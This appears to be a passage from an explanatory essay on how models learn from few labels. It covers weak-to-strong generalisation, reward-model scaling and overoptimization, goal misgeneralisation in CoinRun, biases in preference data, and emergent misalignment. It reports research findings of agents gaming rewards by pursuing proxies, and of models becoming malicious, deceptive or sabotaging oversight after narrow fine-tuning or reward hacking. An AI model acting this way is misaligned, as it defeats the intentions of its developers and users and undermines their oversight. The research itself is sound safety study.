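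A random starting direction in a space with many dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true one. If d is the number of dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. With 10,000 dimensions, that is about 0.01, an angle of 89.4°. Yao and colleagues adapted a theorem by Jones-McCormick, Jagannath and Sen showing that a student with such a start makes no progress as d becomes very large, even if all its labels are correct. The theorem assumes that the student trains on each example once and that the number of examples grows in proportion to d, so it does not rule out success with far more data.

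In a simple model of pretraining, the inputs vary more in one direction than in any other. The student finds this direction without labels, using principal component analysis, and then starts learning the concept from there.

Close to the true direction, noisy labels still help. Let r be the distance between the student's direction and the true one, treating both as points on a sphere of radius 1. The average training step pulls the student towards the truth if

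μ·r² − φ·r > 0

Here μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull the student back, and φ bounds how much the teacher's errors can distort the average step. The condition holds whenever r is greater than φ/μ, so the student keeps approaching until r is about φ/μ. If φ/μ is 0.05, the student gets to within about 3°. Random variation between examples adds further error, which smaller training steps reduce.

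The guarantee requires several further assumptions:

- The main direction in the pretraining data stands out clearly enough for the student to find it.
- That direction is close to the true concept.
- The teacher's errors are small, with φ/μ at most half the radius of the region in which the proof works.
- The training steps are small, and the first three derivatives of f are bounded.

The second assumption is very demanding. For three example curves, the region extends only 0.6° to 6.1° from the true concept, so the proof applies only when the strongest pattern in the pretraining data is already almost identical to the concept people want to teach. The proof also limits the student's error but doesn't compare it with the teacher's, so it doesn't guarantee that the student will surpass the teacher.

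In simulations, Yao and colleagues found that the region can extend to about 50°. However, the curve they used, 2·tanh³(x), never falls, so its average slope is above zero. The simulated concept was therefore not hard in the sense used in the proof, and the region for hard concepts could be narrower.

Another simulation used a teacher 60° from the truth. Students that started about 26° and 46° away did better than the teacher, but they were already closer to the truth before they saw any labels. A test of different learning rates was more informative because it included a student that started out worse than its teacher, with a pretraining direction about 66° from the truth. At suitable learning rates this student surpassed its teacher, which shows that training on weak labels can make a student better than the teacher that produced them.

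### Hundreds of checkpoints

To look for the same dependence in real language models, Yao and colleagues used 154 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, a similar open model, as students. The weak teachers were versions of the same models with about 1 billion weights. Like reward models, the students had to predict which of two chatbot responses people would prefer, for helpfulness in one dataset and harmlessness in the other. The researchers trained each student on 4,000 examples labelled by the teacher and tested it on another 4,000.

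Students built on the earliest checkpoints did worse than their teachers. In Pythia, this was true of roughly the first 15 checkpoints, which cover only the first 4,000 of 143,000 training steps. The students' accuracy then rose above the teacher's and levelled off, though it kept fluctuating. The researchers call this a phase transition, although they also describe the rise as progressive. Both model families showed the pattern on both datasets.

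The researchers also fitted linear probes to the last layer of each checkpoint to measure how well that layer separated the two classes. Over the first 50 checkpoints, they compared the students' accuracy with the probes' accuracy and with the models' loss on ordinary text. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the students' accuracy that each measure explains.

| Model and dataset | Probe accuracy | Loss on text |
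|---|---|---|
| Pythia, harmlessness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Pythia, helpfulness | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| OLMo, harmlessness | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| OLMo, helpfulness | 0.44 | 0.45 |

Separability predicted the students' success better than the loss did in three of the four cases, and about equally well in the fourth. Part of this correlation follows from the method, because the researchers measured each student's accuracy with a linear layer on top of the frozen language model, so that accuracy depends on linear separability, as the probe's does. Separability and accuracy also both rise early in pretraining, when many other abilities improve. A stronger test would compare equally trained models that differ in how well they separate the concept.

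Medvedev and colleagues proved in 2025 that a student can surpass its teacher without pretraining, even in networks with random, untrained features, if the student has many more features than the teacher. Yao and colleagues accept this result and limit their claim to language models, where they consider pretraining necessary.

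## Reward models and other systems trained on scarce human judgments

People can't rate every answer a chatbot gives, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and train a second network, called a reward model, to predict them. They then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model has learned the wrong concept from those few judgments, this training rewards the wrong answers.

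### How comparisons become a score

Most preference data consist of comparisons, in which a rater reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. The reward model is usually a pretrained language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, the score r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first answer:

P = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

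The loss is the cross-entropy on the rater's choice. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, P, the predicted probability that the rater chooses the first answer, is about 0.82. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the first answer and 1.70 if the rater chose the second, and the gradient on the scores is about 4.5 times as large in the second case. A model that gives every answer the same score has a loss of about 0.69, the chance level. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding 10 to all of them doesn't change the loss.

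In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on two public datasets of about 77,000 and 850,000 comparisons. They note that pretraining data exceed preference data by many orders of magnitude. Each choice between two answers carries at most one bit, so the human judgments in the larger dataset would fit in about 106 kilobytes. Morris and colleagues measured a storage capacity of 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, about 236,000 weights could memorise all the judgments, which is roughly 0.01% of a model with 2 billion weights. A lack of storage capacity therefore doesn't force a reward model to learn a general concept.

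### How many comparisons a reward model needs

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how reward models improve when trained on more comparisons between answers. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. In each pair of answers, they labelled the one it scored higher as better. They then trained reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion weights on up to 90,000 of these comparisons.

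With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size barely beat chance. Above that number, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Larger models did not start improving with much less data, although the researchers warn that this result contradicts some of their other findings and may be specific to their set-up.

The models needed more distinct examples rather than more training steps. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better results than one pass, while a single pass over four times as many comparisons gave substantially better results.

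A reward model that beats chance can still mislead a developer who relies on it too heavily. One way to use it is best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the chosen answers become less typical of the chatbot. Gao and his co-authors measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for best-of-n is ln n − (n − 1)/n, and called its square root d. The gold model's average score for the chosen answers followed

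R = d(α − βd)

where α sets how fast the score rises at first and β how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers, and then fall. Past the peak, a larger n mostly finds answers that the reward model overrates. More comparisons led to higher gold scores and less of this decline, but the researchers found no simple formula for the effect.

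Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. They proved that in a simplified model, the average gain in reward is at most

σ·√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The logarithm appears because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws grows. If p is 1 and K does not limit the gain, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9 standard deviations, and 100,000 allow up to 4.9.

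The test of the formula used a gold model with 70 billion weights and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest reward model, the square root of ln M fitted the best gold score with an R² of 0.992. Plain ln M fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while growth in proportion to M fitted badly, at 0.571. For larger reward models with error-free labels, the square-root form fitted significantly better than the alternatives. The results are stronger evidence that the score grows slowly with M than that it follows this exact curve.

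Aouad and colleagues fitted one smooth curve from 600 comparisons upward and reported no threshold at 2,000. Their reward models started from much newer language models, which may already have separated better answers from worse ones, but the prompts and scoring also differed. They used 300 comparisons per prompt and increased the data by raising the number of prompts from two to 1,000, so the curve reflects more varied prompts as well as more comparisons.

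The proof also leaves out what a network has already learned. It treats the rewards of different answers as independent, so a comparison provides no information about an answer outside the dataset. Real reward models generalise to new answers in ways that depend on the features they use.

### The coin at the end of the level

More labels don't help much if two concepts fit all of them equally well. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with the video game CoinRun. Only the coin earned a reward, and during training it was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward.

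The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal.

An agent may hit a coin by accident, so the share of coins it collects can overstate how well it has learned to seek them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Even that small advantage could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

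According to the diversity hypothesis, 100,000 different levels should be enough for general features to form, but these levels did not vary in the coin's position, the one respect that separated the two goals. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents became far less likely to run past it, and more randomisation reduced this further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

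The amount of variation needed depends on the task. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze and varied the cheese's position within a region near the upper right corner. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. In another maze, they trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which fits Hermann and Lampinen's finding that colour is often easier for a network to use than shape.

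The CoinRun agent used different substitutes for the coin when estimating future reward and when choosing actions. Its estimate was highest when it was touching the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got that far.

The 2020 agent with interpretable features also ran past coins when they were in a different place, even though one of its features had seemed to detect coins. A network can therefore have a feature for what people want it to seek without that feature controlling where it goes.

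### When rare cases are too rare

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, worked out when rare training levels can fail to correct an agent that pursues a substitute for the true goal. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals call for different behaviour. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent can follow the substitute everywhere and still count as fully trained, because it loses at most α in average reward.

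An agent that follows the substitute goal can lose much more reward after training than during it. If the two goals require different behavior in a share β of new levels, and the agent loses more than C in each by following the substitute, it falls short of the optimum by more than βC. Suppose such levels make up 2% of training levels, and training stops within 3% of the optimum. If they then make up 90% of new levels, and the agent loses more than 0.5 in each, it loses more than 0.45 of the possible reward. The theorem shows only that such an agent exists, not that training will produce it.

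Abdel Sadek and colleagues proposed training an agent on the levels where its reward falls furthest short of the best possible. For an agent that ignores coins, those are levels where the coin is not at the end. They proved that an agent within ε of the best result under this objective also stays within ε of the best possible reward on new levels of the same kind. In their experiments, existing methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training but sometimes still failed.

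The proof assumes that the reward follows the true goal in the levels that matter. A program can guarantee this in a game, but with human ratings it depends on what the raters notice and prefer.

### What preference datasets reward

A model can learn a preference from comparisons only if the paired answers differ in the relevant respect. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices don't show whether people prefer politeness. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) examined how paired answers differed in seven preference datasets and which differences predicted people's choices. They used a sparse autoencoder to extract features of these differences and a language model to describe each feature in words. Predictions based on about four active features per pair achieved about two thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over chance.

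How the answers were produced strongly affected what a model could learn from the labels. PRISM and Community Alignment both instructed raters to start conversations about values, but they generated the answers differently. PRISM sampled answers from 21 language models, and these differed mainly in style, tone and whether they refused. Community Alignment asked a single model for four answers reflecting diverse values, and these varied more in content.

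Preferences also conflicted across datasets. Reddit users were more likely to choose an answer if it contained jokes, but the paid raters who compared chatbot answers for the HH-RLHF dataset were less likely to. Those raters also preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests. In votes from LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, refusing a request lowered an answer's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the winning answer was often unsafe. Developers who mix such datasets may be training on contradictory labels.

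Some preferences coincided with a feature that raters may not have cared about in itself, much as the coin coincided with the end of the level. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability were 34 points less likely to win. Most of the raters described themselves as politically centre or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain this. The examples suggest that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even where it is relevant.

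When Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on the LMArena votes, it got only 8.9% of the items right on a safety test where guessing would get 25%. They then reversed the 1,000 votes that most strongly favoured an unsafe answer over a refusal. Accuracy rose to 46.2%, with no significant loss on the rest of the benchmark. A fairly small number of labels had a large effect because they bore directly on the distinction between unsafe answers and refusals.

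Reward models can also exaggerate preferences that are weak in their training data. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to increase their length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness, one property at a time. For each property, people judged 100 pairs of versions, with three judgments per pair. The researchers compared the majority choices with those of reward models.

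On average, the properties correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model. Models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs overall, and reward models did so on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed least on list formatting, at about 15%.

The training data partly supported these shortcuts. When only one of two answers had list formatting, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was only 54.4%. That preference is slight compared with the strength of the effect, so the raters' choices may not be the only cause. As with moving the coin, the remedy was to add training examples that broke the shortcut, in this case pairs in which the version with more of the property lost. This reduced overall disagreement to 32.5%, but most of it remained.

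### What reward models keep from their base models

The language model that a reward model is built from also influences its scores. Christian and colleagues gave reward models prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score each one gave to every word or word fragment in its vocabulary. One reward model built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest. Another, built on Meta's Llama, favoured "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data.

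Llama-based reward models ranked words about individual achievement higher than Gemma-based ones did, and words about relationships lower. This pattern held for ten leading reward models and 54 versions of the prompt, and it reversed for questions about the worst thing ever. The underlying language models showed the same difference in the probabilities they gave to these words, even before instruction tuning.

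They then trained their own reward models from Gemma and Llama with identical data and settings. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over the first third of training on the 77,000 comparisons, and then stayed roughly constant. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons, it took about 100,000 to largely remove the gap. That is about 50 times as many as Gao's reward models needed to begin beating chance, though the two experiments are too different for an exact comparison. A reward model can predict many human choices and still have leanings that training on those choices has not corrected.

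Even training on 100,000 comparisons did not close the gap between either of these models and one based on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models. A gap also remained in published Gemma and Llama reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their training included a penalty that preserved the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its leanings.

The researchers compared 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama language models, with between 1 and 70 billion weights, and found that their difference over "Love" and "Freedom" generally grew with model size. The evidence comes mostly from one-word answers, so it doesn't show how much the leanings affect longer answers.

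### Emergent misalignment

A small dataset can also change a model's behavior far more than its makers intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they named emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect did not occur after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational. The insecure code alone therefore can't explain the change. Giving someone flawed code without warning implies something about the programmer's character that providing a requested classroom example does not.

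*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports the same effect after training on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, GPT-4o trained on incorrect car advice gave suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared in a version of GPT-4o without safety training.

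Wang and colleagues also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, by rewarding a reasoning model for incorrect answers. A reward is a single number, so it conveys much less about the wanted behaviour than a written example. The researchers concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

To look for such a representation, they trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text. They compared the features' activity before and after training on bad advice, and found ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. The strongest corresponded to a toxic persona. Increasing its activity made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and decreasing it in the misaligned models suppressed those answers. A "bad boy" persona also appeared in some of the reasoning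 models' chains of thought.

Training on just 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Training on more realistic data had weaker or different effects. Rewarding a model for cheating on real programming tasks made it deceive and sabotage oversight more often, but did not make it broadly malicious.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the analysis on four models with public weights. Training on subtly harmful answers made 17% to 35% of responses misaligned, compared with less than 1% after training on good answers. Increasing a single feature in Gemma 3 27B, without any harmful training, raised the rate to 62%. About a fifth of the features selected by meaning could induce misalignment, while randomly chosen ones almost never did.

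The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. These stories are a plausible but unconfirmed source of the features, because the documents came from a public collection used in place of the models' undisclosed pretraining data. Training on the documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. This shows that the form of the examples, as well as their subject, affects which concept training brings out.

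### Pointing to a concept or predicting the rater

If a few thousand examples can bring out a villainous persona, perhaps a few labels could also bring out a concept of what people want. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, discusses this possibility in *Alignment By Default*. The argument relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that many different systems will learn the same concepts because those concepts are useful summaries for prediction. For example, predicting how a machine will move requires the angle of each gear but not the position of every atom.

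A model that predicts human writing well must represent a great deal about what people value. On this view, human labels only have to point to a concept of human values that pretraining has already produced, rather than build one from nothing. Wentworth put the chance of this succeeding by default at about 10%. He is more confident that models will learn the things people care about than that human values form a single natural concept.

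The main objection comes from work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people can't check the answer. Labels record what raters approved, so "what a rater would approve" fits them at least as well as "what is good", and fits better wherever raters make predictable mistakes. Suppose a confident tone leads raters to choose the worse answer in 50 of 1,000 comparisons. A reward model that tracks only quality can't get its average loss below about 0.20, while one that also predicts the mistakes can approach zero. More labels of the same kind add evidence for approval over quality. Randomising the levels helped in CoinRun because the reward stayed with the coin, but here the comparisons that separate quality from approval reward the model for predicting approval.

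Emergent misalignment is good evidence for part of Wentworth's argument, because it shows that pretrained models contain broad concepts and that narrow training can select them. However, training selected a different concept from the one a plain description of the data would suggest, and presenting the same kind of insecure code as educational was enough to prevent the effect. The experiments also concern a harmful persona, so they do not show that a comparably simple feature represents human values.

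The lasting differences between Gemma and Llama suggest that pretraining does not give all models the same values. Both models clearly represent love and freedom, but they rank them differently. Human values may depend as much on the relative importance of many concepts as on the concepts themselves, and a model could learn all the concepts from text without learning how people weigh them.

The LMArena result supports the objection. Voters favoured answers that complied with harmful requests, and the reward model learned to favour them too, regardless of what its base model had already learned about safety. Changing 1,000 votes corrected this, but only because the researchers knew which votes to change, so the method can't correct mistakes that nobody can recognise.

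The findings on jargon and vagueness fit neither position well. A reward model that had learned what raters approve would agree with raters on these pairs, and one that had learned what is good should not favour vague answers. These models had partly learned easy cues instead. The decline that Gao and his co-authors measured is a similar failure. In their experiments the gold model was the rater, and the reward model still did not learn to predict its ratings accurately. Experiments with a gold model can't separate the two positions, because they define a good answer as one the rater scores highly.

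A direct test needs raters who make systematic errors and experimenters who know the right answers. Research on weak-to-strong generalisation comes close, because it trains strong models on a weak model's labels, which contain known mistakes. The strong models became more accurate than the labels but started to copy the mistakes after long training. Both positions may therefore describe the same model at different times, with concepts from pretraining guiding it early on and the rater's errors gaining influence later.
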